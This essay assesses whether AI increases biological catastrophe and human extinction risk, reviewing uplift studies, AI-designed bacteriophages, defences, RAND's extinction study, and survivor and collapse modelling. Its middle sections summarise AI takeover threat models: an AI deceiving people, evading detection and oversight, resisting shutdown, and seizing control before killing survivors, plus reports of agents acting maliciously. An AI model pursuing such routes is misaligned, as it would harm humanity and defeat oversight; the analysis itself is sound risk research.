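Sceptics of AI-assisted bioweapons argue that a chatbot can't pass on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that scientists acquire over years at the bench and find hard to put into words. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), a RAND paper, argues that assessors have overrated this barrier and that relying on it creates a false sense of security.

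They argue from past cases, including a Norwegian extremist who carried out difficult chemistry to build a bomb, that language models can put into words much of what a determined person needs for a technical project. They then questioned three models from 2024, judged the guidance accurate, and concluded that such models could already guide motivated users towards biological weapons. They also consider existing benchmarks inadequate and propose better ones.

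Brent and McKelvey's evidence about the models, however, comes from conversations rather than laboratory results. Novices in the trial had newer models than the ones Brent and McKelvey tested and still received a good deal of wrong advice. One possible explanation is that experts can ask precise questions and notice errors, whereas a novice may not know what to ask next. Hong and colleagues raise this to explain the gap between benchmarks and their own results. Accurate guidance may well have been available in 2024 to someone able to recognise it, but the trial gives little support to the claim that a novice could have obtained it and acted on it.

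In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) divide the barrier into skills that take different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner needs days to learn basic manual techniques with supervision and weeks without it. Learning to run a whole procedure in order takes weeks to months, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes takes years. They accept that expert judgement is an obstacle for novices, but argue that some dangerous outcomes don't require it.

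The trial partly supports both sides. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells without a teacher, far more than the researchers had expected. Yet only nine of the 153 participants completed all three core tasks. Basic skills seem to be a weaker barrier than sceptics have claimed, but completing a long project remains hard, for reasons that include poor planning and poor manual skills.

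### From laboratory uplift to more frequent attacks

The 1.42 figure describes a typical laboratory task, so an assessor can't multiply the frequency of attacks by it. An attacker also has to complete every stage that the trial left out. If AI doesn't help with those stages, the overall chance of success rises by no more than the chance of completing the laboratory work. The gains compound if AI helps with several of them. The number of people who try could also change, since some may attempt an attack only because they believe AI makes it feasible.

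Other causes of outbreaks also weaken the link between laboratory uplift and outbreak risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold laboratory uplift with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. A less than proportional increase makes sense because states and laboratory accidents can also cause such outbreaks, and neither involves novices.

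Actual cases provide little evidence of how AI could change the worst case. Digi24 describes an alleged 2025 plot in India in which suspects used chatbots to look for information about a toxin, but it's unclear whether the answers helped them. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a bioweapons project, obtained biological materials, or made or released a pathogen.

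### What design tools could not do in 2025

The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) is the most thorough assessment of how severe an AI-enabled biological catastrophe could be. Its committee of US experts examined biological design tools, but not general chatbots, and considered three harmful uses in order of difficulty.

The easiest task was designing toxins and other single molecules. Existing tools could do this, but the committee expected the resulting harm to be local, because a toxin doesn't spread from person to person. Modifying an existing pathogen to cause worse disease was harder. Tools could model some narrow features related to this, but with serious limitations. The hardest task was designing a new virus from scratch, which no available tool could do.

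The National Academies committee traced the gap mainly to missing data. AlphaFold, an AI model that predicts the shapes of proteins, learned from about 200,000 experimentally determined structures. Researchers had deposited more than 15 million genetic sequences of the virus that causes Covid-19, but had measured how the virus behaves for only a small fraction of them. A model can't learn which sequences make a virus more dangerous if nobody has recorded how dangerous each one is. The committee knew of no dataset that could train a model to design a new virus.

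Biology adds difficulties that more data may not remove. How a virus spreads and how sick it makes people depend on the host and on many parts of the virus working together. Many viruses stop working well after only a few changes, and their later evolution may be impossible to predict even with excellent tools. Any design would need laboratory testing, and the committee found that design tools did not make physical production easier.

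The committee thought that if someone did overcome these obstacles, a newly designed virus could have the worst consequences of the three uses, because nobody would have prepared for it and countermeasures would come later. Designing such a virus was also the use furthest from what AI could do. The committee recommended that the US government watch for specific warning signs, including a model that can predictably generate a new virus able to replicate.

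### AI-generated viruses of bacteria

Part of that warning sign appeared within months, when scientists at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported in 2025 that an AI model had generated complete genomes for new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. *Science* published the study in August 2026. According to Engadget's *AI is now making new viruses*, the model produced about 700,000 candidates. The team made 285 of them, and 16 worked. Some reproduced faster than the natural virus the team had based them on.

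The result makes the committee's statement that no tool could design a virus out of date, at least for very simple viruses. But "predictably" is still too strong a word. Only 5.6% of the 285 genomes the team made produced a working virus, and those were already the most promising of the 700,000. The designs also belonged to the family of a single small, well-studied virus, so the model was producing variations on a known pattern.

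These viruses infect *E. coli* and cannot infect people. A human pandemic virus would need to multiply in human cells, withstand the immune system and spread from person to person, and the study tested none of these. The developers had also excluded viruses of humans, animals and plants from the training data of Evo 2, one of the project's two models. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *AI‑Designed Viruses Are a Test of Whether Biosecurity Can Keep Pace*, that model performed poorly on proteins from viruses that infect humans. Another developer could include such viruses in its training data, so the exclusion offers less lasting reassurance than the lack of suitable data.

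Commentators disagree about how close AI is to enabling gravely dangerous biological designs. Coller, in *We Aren't Ready for the New Age of Biological Threats*, writes that someone with a properly trained model could produce such a design without great difficulty. The National Academies' findings suggest that training the model properly would be the difficult part. Thomas Inglesby and Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, quoted in Common Dreams' *Scientists Sound Alarm on AI-Generated Biological Viruses Amid Unregulated Industry*, make the more limited claim that AI can now compose viral genomes and that the rules to guide its safe use don't exist.

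Kaelber (2026), who works on AI-assisted bioengineering and on how natural viruses move between species, takes a middle position in *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*. He thinks AI tools already help moderately skilled people alter existing viruses in important ways, including making them resistant to drugs, but can't invent a new virus from nothing or replace the supplies needed to make one. He points to the design of proteins that attach to a chosen target, where the share of designs that work rose from about 1 in 1,000 in 2022 to about half in 2025. A small team can now make progress that was previously out of reach. However, that figure covers only single proteins and is weak evidence of whether a whole altered virus would spread.

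He also names two biologists, Claus Wilke and David Bellamy, whom he considers too dismissive of the threat. At the other extreme, the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense claims, in a statement that appears in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, that AI "can already design novel biological threats". This is correct if "threats" includes toxins, but no public evidence supports it for pandemic viruses.

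Some people with scientific training have asked AI for help with making pathogens or toxins more dangerous. In September 2026, Anthropic disclosed five cases in which users hid their countries while asking its chatbot Claude for such help. Digi24 notes that legitimate laboratories run similar experiments to prepare for pandemics, so the requests don't prove an intention to cause harm.

Nobody has publicly shown that AI can design a biological agent worse for people than natural ones, and testing this directly would mean creating such an agent. An assessor who rates the worst case as more severe because of AI is therefore relying on judgement about future tools. Mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, are another possible reason to raise the rating, separate from AI design tools.

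### Whether better defences would arrive in time

AI could also lower severity. The National Academies describe how AI can be used in disease surveillance and to design vaccines and antibodies. These uses could reduce both the attack rate and the fatality rate, and earlier detection would allow restrictions to start while there are still few cases. Screening orders for synthetic DNA, on which the United States issued new rules in 2026, makes attacks harder to carry out, so it affects their frequency rather than their severity.

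Timing limits how much these tools can achieve. The G7 countries have endorsed a goal of having a vaccine ready within 100 days of identifying a dangerous pathogen. An unchecked disease with an R0 of 3 could reach everyone in 21 rounds of transmission, which would take 105 days at five days per round, so even a vaccine that met the goal would arrive too late for most of the first wave. If people halved their contacts from the start, the same growth in cases would take about 56 rounds, or 280 days, which would leave time for the vaccine.

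Coller, who organised a symposium on mRNA and national security in January 2026, argues that a designed pathogen would leave even less time. The 100-day goal assumes a natural disease that spreads from animals in a particular place. With a designed pathogen, the first warning might be patients who are already ill. At the same rate of spread, a 30-day delay in recognising the disease would allow six more rounds of transmission, by which point each round would cause about 730 times as many new infections. Better detection could therefore save more lives than a slightly faster vaccine. Radical Numerics, a start-up, claims that its AI model can identify natural and AI-engineered pathogens, but a company's claim about its own product is weak evidence of how well it would work in an outbreak.

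Vaccine design was already quick compared with testing and manufacturing. In 2020, scientists designed a candidate within days of the Covid-19 virus's genetic sequence being published, but the United States did not have doses until the end of the year. AI that designed a vaccine instantly would have saved only those first days. Vaccine researchers told the National Academies that AI had sped up their design work but that laboratory testing remained essential. Manufacturing also limits defenders, who need billions of doses, more than it limits an attacker whose agent multiplies by infecting people. Coller therefore wants a permanent programme that could develop and produce countermeasures at emergency speed, even if it sat unused for decades.

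The UK has set up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in commitments from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*. The lab will support the discovery of medicines and vaccines and try to prevent AI from helping anyone build a biological weapon.

Such investment will probably help most against known pathogens and their close relatives, for which scientists can prepare tests, treatments and vaccine designs in advance. Kaelber would make the ability to counter known viruses the foundation of defence because he expects near-term AI threats to resemble them. Against a new agent, defenders would start with less knowledge and the delay would be longer. No pandemic has yet tested the current tools, so an assessor has little basis for assuming they would prevent a fixed share of deaths, especially in the most severe scenarios.

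## Whether enough people would survive to sustain the species

A pandemic that killed 99% of humanity would leave about 82 million people, slightly fewer than live in Germany today. One that killed 99.99% would leave about 820,000. Either would be the worst event in human history, but neither would by itself cause extinction. After estimating a death toll, an assessor has to work out where the survivors are, whether the disease can reach them later, and whether they can have enough children to replace themselves.

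A natural disease seems very unlikely to leave too few survivors to sustain the species. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, knows of no credible work that describes a plausible way for a natural pandemic to be the main cause of extinction. The disease would have to spread to nearly everyone and kill or sterilise almost all of them. He finds it more plausible that a pandemic would contribute to extinction alongside other causes. The risk from engineered agents is harder to dismiss, because the limits that evolution places on natural diseases may not apply to them.

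### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon, May 2025) tested the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. Michael Vermeer, the lead author, explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the researchers thought people were too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed for AI to wipe them out.

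One convincing counterexample would refute the hypothesis, so they tried to build one from each of three threats: nuclear war, pathogens and climate change. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. A global catastrophe or a collapse of society did not count as a counterexample. They gave no probabilities because they doubted that forecasts of extinction by 2100, which often range from 0% to 10%, are much use to policymakers.

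The RAND team found no plausible way for an AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. They judged deliberate geoengineering a true extinction threat but could not see how AI would be instrumental in it. For pathogens, they could not determine whether extinction was likely but wrote that "we cannot rule out the possibility", according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report.

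Vermeer shows how hard it would be to cause extinction by noting that killing 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. To reduce today's population to 5,000, the threshold in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a disease would have to leave only about six people in every ten million alive.

His figure assumes that everyone catches the disease. In the earlier example with an R0 of 3, about 490 million people escaped infection, roughly 600 times as many as would survive infection at 99.99% lethality. When a disease is that lethal, the number of survivors depends far more on how many people escape infection than on a slight increase in lethality.

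RAND's team reached a similar conclusion. They judged that lethality close to 100% was probably achievable. That judgment concerns future capabilities, since the National Academies found no tool in 2025 that could design even one new virus. RAND's team saw the main obstacle to extinction as isolation. Communities would inevitably cut themselves off from a pandemic that threatened the species, and an AI would have to infect or kill them too.

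The team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it had that objective, controlled the necessary physical systems, could persuade or deceive people so that they helped it and did not detect it, and could keep operating without human maintainers. The last requirement would be especially hard to meet in a pandemic, because the disease would kill the people who run power stations and data centres while isolated communities were still alive.

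They also concluded that extinction was implausible unless someone deliberately sought it. If so, a laboratory accident or an attack with a limited aim is unlikely to cause extinction, however many people it kills. This reasoning is stronger for diseases that need human hosts to spread than for agents that could persist in the environment.

Current AI falls well short of the four requirements. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report's finding that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control. They would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously. Those cases are relevant to deception and evasion, but they aren't evidence that an AI could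 maintain a power grid after its operators had died.

### Criticism of the RAND report

The Existential Risk Observatory (2025) objects in *Yes RAND AI could really cause human extinction* that an AI would not need to kill everyone at once. People who seize power usually break their opponents' ability or will to resist. The Netherlands surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in 8,000 of the country's inhabitants. An AI that gained control in a similar way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. Isolation would then protect people much less, because the AI would not need to act quickly.

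A commenter thought the article unfairly changed the question, because RAND had deliberately studied only techniques that could kill everyone. The commenter wanted a concrete example of one that RAND had missed. The reply was that control makes killing everyone easier, as past genocides show. The Dutch case supports that reply better than the article explains, since the occupiers went on to murder around 100,000 of the country's Jews.

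The objection succeeds against Vermeer's general claim that it would be very hard for AI to kill everyone, because RAND did not study this route to extinction. It is much weaker against the finding on pathogens. If an AI used a pandemic to seize power, the danger of extinction would come mainly from what the AI did afterwards, and neither the death toll nor the number of survivors would measure that danger. If a person released the pathogen and no AI took control, the objection would not apply.

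The Observatory also objects that RAND gave no reason why an advanced AI would confine itself to three kinds of threat. This is a sound objection because examining three kinds of threat can't rule out a scenario involving a fourth. RAND accepts that an attacker might combine several methods, in which case a pathogen would not have to kill nearly everyone by itself. The figure of 800,000 survivors therefore applies only to disease acting alone.

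RAND thought an AI would need either human help or generally capable robots to act in the physical world. The Observatory replies that an AI could hire or persuade people. That seems a fair answer for the early stages of an attack, but it is less convincing for the later stages, when those people would be dying or in hiding.

### Why an epidemic usually fades before it kills the last host

Biologists also have reasons to expect survivors. In the simplest models of one disease and one host species, the disease dies out before the host does, because an infected animal meets fewer others as the population thins out. Suppose each case causes three more at first. If the disease kills nine-tenths of the animals, the survivors live at a tenth of the original density, and each case causes only 0.3 more, which is too few to sustain the disease.

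McCallum, Foufopoulos and Grogan (2024), in *Infectious disease as a driver of declines and extinctions*, draw on a 2005 analysis by de Castro and Bolker to explain when this protection fails. It can fail, for example, when other species, or other life stages of the same species, carry the infection without much harm. These carriers, called reservoirs, keep producing infections while the vulnerable host declines. *To Lose Both Would Look Like Carelessness*, a 2006 article on Tasmanian devils, reported that no pathogen confined to one host species was known to have driven that species entirely extinct.

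The devils illustrate another exception. They have a contagious facial cancer that spreads through biting, especially during mating. An animal may seek out about as many mates in a sparse population as in a dense one. If so, transmission depends on the proportion of animals infected, not on how many live nearby. Each case would still cause three more after nine-tenths of the population had died, and there would be no population density below which the disease died out. The cancer still threatens the devils, but McCallum and colleagues report that genes related to resistance have evolved rapidly in them.

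The last exception is that a few chance deaths can drive a population extinct once disease or something else has reduced it to a handful of individuals.

Human diseases seem to fit the more dangerous pattern. *Pathogens, Social Networks, and the Paradox of Transmission Scaling* reports that blood-test data for a range of directly transmitted human pathogens are roughly consistent with an R0 that stays the same in communities of different sizes. A likely explanation is that villagers and city dwellers both infect mainly their families, friends and colleagues, so a lower population density would give people little automatic protection. However, these data come from people living normally. Survivors of a catastrophe could choose to avoid strangers, which frogs and Tasmanian devils cannot do.

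Communities with few visitors can also escape an epidemic by chance. *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence* gives the standard formula for the probability that one infected individual starts an epidemic in a population with no immunity, which is 1 − 1/R0. With an R0 of 3, a village that receives one infected visitor has a 33% chance of escaping, but after five separate introductions the chance is only 0.4%. Some infections also disappear from small communities after an outbreak because they run out of people to infect, as measles does in communities below a critical size.

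### What wildlife extinctions show

Disease contributed to 3.7% of known species extinctions between 1500 and 2008, according to a figure that ÓhÉigeartaigh cites. McCallum and colleagues trace the figure to 31 cases out of 833. They think such counts are probably too low, because pathogens are hard to detect after a species has gone and most extinctions have several causes.

The Christmas Island rats show how much luck it takes to make a convincing case that disease caused an extinction. Black rats arrived in 1899, and both native rat species had apparently vanished within about a decade. Museums happened to hold native rats from before and after the arrival, and researchers found that only the later specimens carried genetic traces of a parasite common in black rats. People at the time had also described widespread sickness among the native animals. Even so, nobody can now test how lethal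 the parasite was to the native rats.

Chytridiomycosis, a fungal skin disease of amphibians, is the worst known wildlife disease. McCallum and colleagues, citing a 2019 study by Scheele and colleagues, say it has caused more than 70 extinctions and endangered about 500 species. The fungus spreads through water, and tadpoles and more tolerant frog species act as reservoirs, so it can keep killing members of a vulnerable species even when very few remain.

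Lambert and colleagues disputed the count in a 2020 comment in *Science*, arguing that the data and methods linking the disease to the decline of some 500 species were deficient and that the true number remained unknown. Scheele's team defended its conclusions. The dispute is partly about what proof one can demand of an event nobody observed. *Infectious Disease, Endangerment, and Extinction* points out that explanations of single extinctions aren't strictly testable, and treats a cause as more plausible if it has affected species repeatedly. The fungus meets that criterion even if the true count is much lower than 70.

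For judging the risk of human extinction, the exact count matters less than the conditions that produced it. Unlike a disease that only people carry, a lethal one that also lived harmlessly in widespread animals could reach people who avoided all human contact. The amphibian evidence therefore supports concern about animal reservoirs far more than it supports a general claim that epidemics exterminate their hosts. Humans also have quarantine, medicine and stored food, which frogs lack.

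### Islands as refuges

Many of the extinctions that biologists attribute to disease happened on islands. McCallum and colleagues explain that island populations are often small, and that invading species bring new pathogens with which isolated animals have no evolutionary experience. People have proposed islands as refuges for humanity because isolation protects the inhabitants as long as the disease stays away, but the same isolation may leave them more vulnerable if it arrives.

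Death rates in the 1918 influenza pandemic varied widely among Pacific islands. *Modeling the Impact of Pandemic Influenza on Pacific Islands* (Wilson, Mansoor and colleagues, 2005) reports that influenza killed about 5% of people in Fiji, 10% in Tahiti and 19% to 22% in Western Samoa. The worldwide share was at most about 5%. American Samoa, which neighbours Western Samoa, kept infected ships out and recorded no influenza deaths.

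Islands also did relatively well in the Covid-19 pandemic. Jehn and colleagues cite excess mortality of 64.8 per 100,000 people on islands, compared with 194.3 elsewhere, even though islands generally scored worse on health security. Strict border control probably explains part of the gap, but islands differ from other countries in many ways, and these figures don't separate the causes.

In 2020, Boyd and Wilson ranked island nations as refuges from extreme pandemics, combining measures of each country's population, location, resources and society into one score. Australia scored highest, followed closely by New Zealand and then Iceland, with the others well behind. The ranking depends on the choice of measures and their weights. It also did not address how fast a country could close its borders, which may matter more than anything in the score.

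The plan's obvious weakness is that a government may close its borders too late. French Polynesia confirmed its first Covid-19 case the day after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, according to *Coronavirus*, an article on the small island states of the Pacific. Guam, a hub for travellers to other islands, also reported cases soon afterwards. *Protecting an island nation from extreme pandemic threats*, a modelling study of border closure, concludes that a government would have to act before it knew much about the disease. Even well-organised governments should assume a relatively high chance that they will close too late or that the disease will get in later. A failed closure can still delay the disease long enough to prepare hospitals and vaccinate essential workers.

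Dependence on imports is another weakness. Jehn and colleagues judge that societies that import critical supplies such as food and energy are likely to be vulnerable, whereas subsistence farmers and small remote communities may be more resilient. An island that turns away every ship to avoid infection also loses imported fuel, medicines and spare parts. A closure that works for six months might fail after three years, when people grow desperate enough to trade.

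A deliberate attack could also defeat an island's isolation, which is why RAND's requirement that an AI be able to finish off isolated communities matters so much. An ordinary epidemic spreads along the routes people travel, but an attacker who wanted extinction would have to breach every refuge, including those that had already closed. Missing just one would be enough for the species to survive. Iceland alone has almost 400,000 inhabitants, far more than the few thousand that Vermeer considers sufficient.

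### How small a population can persist

Biologists define a species' minimum viable population as the smallest population with a given chance of surviving for a given time. The number is meaningful only when both the chance and the time are stated, because a group that is likely to last 50 years may be far too small to last 1,000.

In a small population, people soon have few potential partners who are not relatives. Children of relatives are more likely to inherit two copies of the same harmful gene, and the population gradually loses the genetic variety that would help it adapt to new diseases. In a standard model, a population loses 1/(2N) of its genetic variety each generation, where N is the effective population size, meaning the size of an idealised population that would lose variety at the same rate as the real one. An effective size of 50 means a loss of 1% per generation, and an effective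 size of 500 means a loss of 0.1%.

Conservation biologists have long used those two sizes as a rule of thumb, with 50 meant to avoid serious inbreeding in the short term and 500 to keep the ability to adapt in the long term. Because some people have no children and others have many, an effective size of 500 usually requires a real population several times larger. In 2007, Traill and colleagues compiled published estimates of the minimum viable population for 212 species and found a median of about 4,200. Both approaches somewhat support Vermeer's "few thousand", although no one has derived that number specifically for people after a pandemic.

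Survivors' age, sex and fertility matter as much as their number. A few hundred young adults might be able to continue the species, while the 50,000 elderly or infertile survivors in the earlier example could not.

Chance affects the smallest groups most. If a band has four children, the probability that all are the same sex is 1 in 8, but with 40 children it is negligible. A bad harvest, a fire or the death of the only midwife can also destroy a group of 15 people, but rarely a group of 1,500.

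### The recovery of Amazonian peoples

The best human evidence comes from censuses of 238 Indigenous societies in Brazil that survived contact with outsiders, analyzed in *Crash and rebound of indigenous populations in lowland South America* (Hamilton, Walker and Kesler, 2014). Among the societies with records of the population decline after contact, three out of four lost more than 80% of their people.

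Most surviving societies then recovered quickly. Hamilton and colleagues found the lowest census around or after contact for each of 128 societies. These counts ranged from 2 to 3,086 people, with a median of 108. Most of the societies were growing again within a decade, typically by 3% to 4% a year, which is among the fastest growth on record for any human population. Some of the increase came from immigration and groups merging. Epidemics also tend to kill the very young and the old, so the remaining adults could have children quickly.

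The team then simulated groups of different sizes over the century after contact, with death rates raised for the first 20 years. Groups of two died out in 98% of the simulations, while groups of more than 500 almost never did. Conditions affected survival most in groups of about 15, because smaller groups depended mainly on luck and larger ones could absorb more losses.

Hamilton and colleagues conclude that the minimum viable population in the Brazilian Amazon is about 100. That figure is too optimistic for assessing a global catastrophe. It is based on the lowest sizes of societies that still exist and excludes the roughly 75% of known societies that colonisation destroyed, which left no later census. The simulations also covered only 100 years, left out inbreeding, and assumed that women had an average of 5.8 children, though survivors in a rich country might have far fewer.

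The comparison is also too optimistic about survivors of a worldwide disaster for other reasons. Amazonian peoples already knew how to feed themselves from the land around them, and many could join neighbouring groups. Access to medicine may also have helped them, whereas survivors of a global pandemic might have no outside help. Growth did not differ measurably with distance from roads or towns, but Hamilton and colleagues warn that such an effect would be hard to detect.

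More epidemics can follow the first. Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill (2015), in *Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia*, compiled records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. Death rates fell with time since a society's peaceful contact with outsiders, and they also fell over the whole period. A group that survived its first years of exposure to new diseases therefore had better prospects later.

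As in sixteenth-century Mexico, disease was probably not the only cause of the losses. *The immunogenetic impact of European colonization in the Americas* describes a rival explanation in which war, killings, poor sanitation and falling birth rates also contributed. If this explanation is right, the recovery is evidence of resilience to several disasters at once.

Genetic studies confirm how severe the losses were. *Population Histories and Genomic Diversity of South American Natives* estimates that the effective size of Native American groups fell by about 90% on average in the last 20 generations, and by more than 99% in two groups from Mexico. These aren't death rates, because effective size isn't a head count, but they do show that whole peoples have persisted for at least several centuries after losing most of their breeding population.

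If a population of 820,000 survivors grew by 4% a year, it would reach 8.2 billion in about 235 years. At 1% a year, it would take about 930 years. Before industrialisation, the world's population grew much more slowly than either rate over the long run, so returning to eight billion would probably also require restoring modern farming and medicine.

### Why it matters where the survivors are

The 800,000 people in Vermeer's example could be far more or far less able to sustain the species than one would expect from their number. If a disease infected everyone and spared one person in 10,000 at random, a city of ten million would have about 1,000 survivors and a town of 10,000 would have about one. Nine out of ten villages of 1,000 people would have none, and only about 1 in 200 would have two or more. Many survivors would have to travel through a ruined country to find anyone else, and some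 would be children or too old to have children.

Survival would not be completely random. Millett and Snyder-Beattie mention that an extinction-level disease would have to overcome rare genetic resistance. Resistance that runs in families would leave some relatives alive together. They would manage daily survival better than people left alone, but the survivors would have less genetic variety than a random group.

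Now suppose that the same 800,000 people survived in 800 communities of 1,000 that the disease never reached. These communities would still have parents, children, elders and people who know how to farm or fish. Each would also have more than 500 people, the size at which extinction within a century became very rare in the Amazonian simulations. A single population of 800,000 on one island would have even more potential partners, skills and genetic variety, but one later outbreak could reach everyone.

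The species is more likely to survive if people live in many separate groups, even if each group is fragile. If each of 100 isolated groups had a 90% chance of dying out, and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them died out would be about 1 in 38,000. Their fates might not be independent, though, because a volcanic winter, a new wave of the disease or a persistent attacker could threaten every group at once. RAND researchers warn, according to The Sociable, that even a viable surviving population could face a high risk of extinction because it would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe.

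The survivors would also face a conflict between avoiding infection and finding partners. Groups that stayed apart would be safer from the disease, but the smallest might die out for lack of people of the right age and sex. Contact between groups would solve that problem but could bring the infection back, unless they could tell who was still carrying it.

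## Whether society would collapse and could rebuild

Whether a society collapses after a severe pandemic depends mostly on how many workers its basic services can lose, and for how long. Disease leaves farms, power stations and water pipes intact but removes the people who run them, for a few weeks if they are ill or frightened and permanently if they die.

Deaths and absences strain those services differently. If a disease killed half of all people at random, the survivors would need about half as much food, and there would be as many farmers per person as before. If half of all workers stayed home out of fear, everyone would still need to eat. In the short run, absence can cut supplies per person more than death does. But in services that need a minimum crew, having fewer people to serve does little to offset the loss of workers. A water plant, for example, needs almost as many operators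 to serve half a city as to serve all of it.

### How a shortage of workers could spread

Some services can spare very few people. According to *Models for managing the impact of an epidemic* (2015), about 90% of the staff at a water treatment plant are critical to keeping it running, and a refinery would have to shut if it lost 30% of its staff. Small specialist teams are especially vulnerable to absences. If a control room needs five particular people and each has an independent 70% chance of being fit for work, all five will be fit only about 17% of the time.

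*Developing back-up plans to protect vital sectors in catastrophic pandemics*, by Mulhall, Ozbek and colleagues, describes how shortages could spread from one sector to another. A single infection can send a whole control-room shift into quarantine, so a power company without a plan could run out of operators within weeks. Water pumps, refrigerators and telephone networks would then stop once their backup generators ran out of fuel. Fuel deliveries would face the same shortages, since they depend on refineries and drivers. People without clean water or medicine would fall ill from other causes, leaving fewer able to work. Mulhall and colleagues expect that a collapse of the energy sector would bring down all the other vital sectors.

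Fear alone can start the process. During the 2014–2016 Ebola outbreak, Liberia's rice yields fell by 12% nationally and by up to 25% in the worst-affected districts, largely because people feared infection, though only a small share of Liberians caught the disease. In late May 2020, up to half the workers at US meat plants stayed away for fear of Covid-19, according to *The Canadian pork industry and COVID‐19*.

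Official plans assume large absences from work even for influenza, a much milder threat. *Pandemic influenza*, an article on occupational medicine, reports that the Public Health Agency of Canada expected absenteeism of 35% to 50% over a wave and 15% to 27% at its peak. Health services could lose a larger share of their staff. *Behavioural responses to influenza pandemics* cites a UK survey in which illness and childcare together could cut health workers' attendance by 45% at the peak.

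*How resilient is the United States' food system to pandemics?* (Huff, Beyeler and colleagues, 2015) simulated how such absences would affect the flow of food from farms to shops. In their model, losing more than 25% of available labour causes serious and widespread shortages. Canada's expected peak in absences ranges from well below that threshold to just above it, so a pandemic much more frightening than influenza could easily cross it.

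Results like this depend heavily on how a modeller connects the sectors. Suppose farming, processing and transport each work at 80% of capacity. If the slowest stage limits the output, 80% of the usual food reaches the shops. If each stage loses a fifth of what the previous one delivers, only 51% does. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, describe a shift in the field from simple causal chains towards highly connected networks. Failures can spread by more routes in a network, but people also have more places to stop them, for example by rationing fuel or lending operators to a neighbouring utility.

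### What Covid-19 tested

Covid-19 tested the first stages of the cascade. US livestock processing fell by up to 45%, according to *An agent-based model of COVID-19 in the food industry*, and farmers had to dump milk and leave crops in the field. A third of US water utilities reported staff shortages that affected their operations. However, water service continued and there was no famine.

Deniz Berfin Karakoc of Arizona State University and her collaborators examined US freight records from 2018 to 2022, a period that included the COVID-19 pandemic, a trade war, floods and drought. They found that food distribution never fully collapsed, according to ASU News' *America stress-tested its food system, and it mostly held* (2026). The problems came from disrupted harvesting and processing and from panic buying, and the system recovered within about a year. Cities recovered more slowly than rural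 areas because food processing and restaurants are concentrated in cities.

The result is good evidence that a global pandemic won't necessarily topple a modern food system, but weaker evidence about a far deadlier pandemic. Annual freight totals don't show short interruptions in supply, which could still leave a city without food. The shock to farm labour was also small. Mulhall and colleagues cite a nationwide shortage of 1.9% and a 2.6% fall in farm production in 2020, far below the 25% loss at which Huff and colleagues' simulated system failed.

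There seems to be no validated model that converts a pandemic's death rate into the chance that a power grid or food system fails. In *Current Data Gaps in Modeling Essential Worker Absenteeism Due to COVID-19*, White, Schlegelmilch and colleagues (2020) tried to model only worker absence, and lacked good data on how soon hospital patients return to work, how many people stay home to care for relatives, and how mental health affects the return to work. Assessors therefore rely on expert opinion. The United Nations briefing *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues, 2023) used a survey with 254 responses to identify which of 302 known hazards could escalate into a global catastrophe. Deadly pandemics were among the ten it selected, but the survey can't show how deadly a pandemic would have to be to cause collapse.

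Protecting vital workers could stop the cascade early. Mulhall and colleagues' central estimate is that the United States would need 29 million reusable, high-grade respirators (90% interval 11 to 64 million) to protect these workers for three months, and could quickly gather 6.6 million from stockpiles, shops and factories. Another version of the model puts the need at 33 million and the supply at 7.1 million.

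Much of the uncertainty about how many respirators vital workers would need comes from the definition of a vital worker, which covers anything from 10 to 45 million people. Even under the most favourable assumptions, in which 70% of 10 million workers need one respirator each, they would need 7 million, and national stockpiles hold an estimated 390,000. The workers who make and deliver respirators would need only about 270,000, so a government could protect them first, expand production and then equip everyone else. Other workers could live on site, as some power-plant staff did in 2020, though one infection might then disable a whole team.

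### Farming without industry

If the cascade did cause a lasting failure of the power grid, farms would lose fuel, fertiliser and pesticides. Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023), in *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, estimated the effect on wheat, rice, corn and soybeans, which supply 57% of the calories in the human diet. They fitted a statistical model to worldwide maps of crop yields, climate and farming methods, then used it to predict yields without industrial inputs.

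In the first year, while farmers ration their remaining stocks of inputs, yields fall by 15% to 37%, depending on the crop. Once the stocks are gone, the loss is 35% to 48%. Parts of Europe, the Americas and Asia could lose up to 75%, while most African countries lose less because they use fewer inputs.

Actual losses could be larger than these estimates. Moersdorf and colleagues think their estimate is too low because they lacked the data to include improved crop varieties. Their model also covers only the harvest per hectare. It doesn't estimate how many hectares people could sow and reap by hand, or how much grain they could move to cities without diesel. The model assumes that infrastructure has already failed worldwide, and Moersdorf and colleagues don't estimate the probability that a pandemic would cause this. They say only that the disease would have to be considerably deadlier than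 Covid-19.

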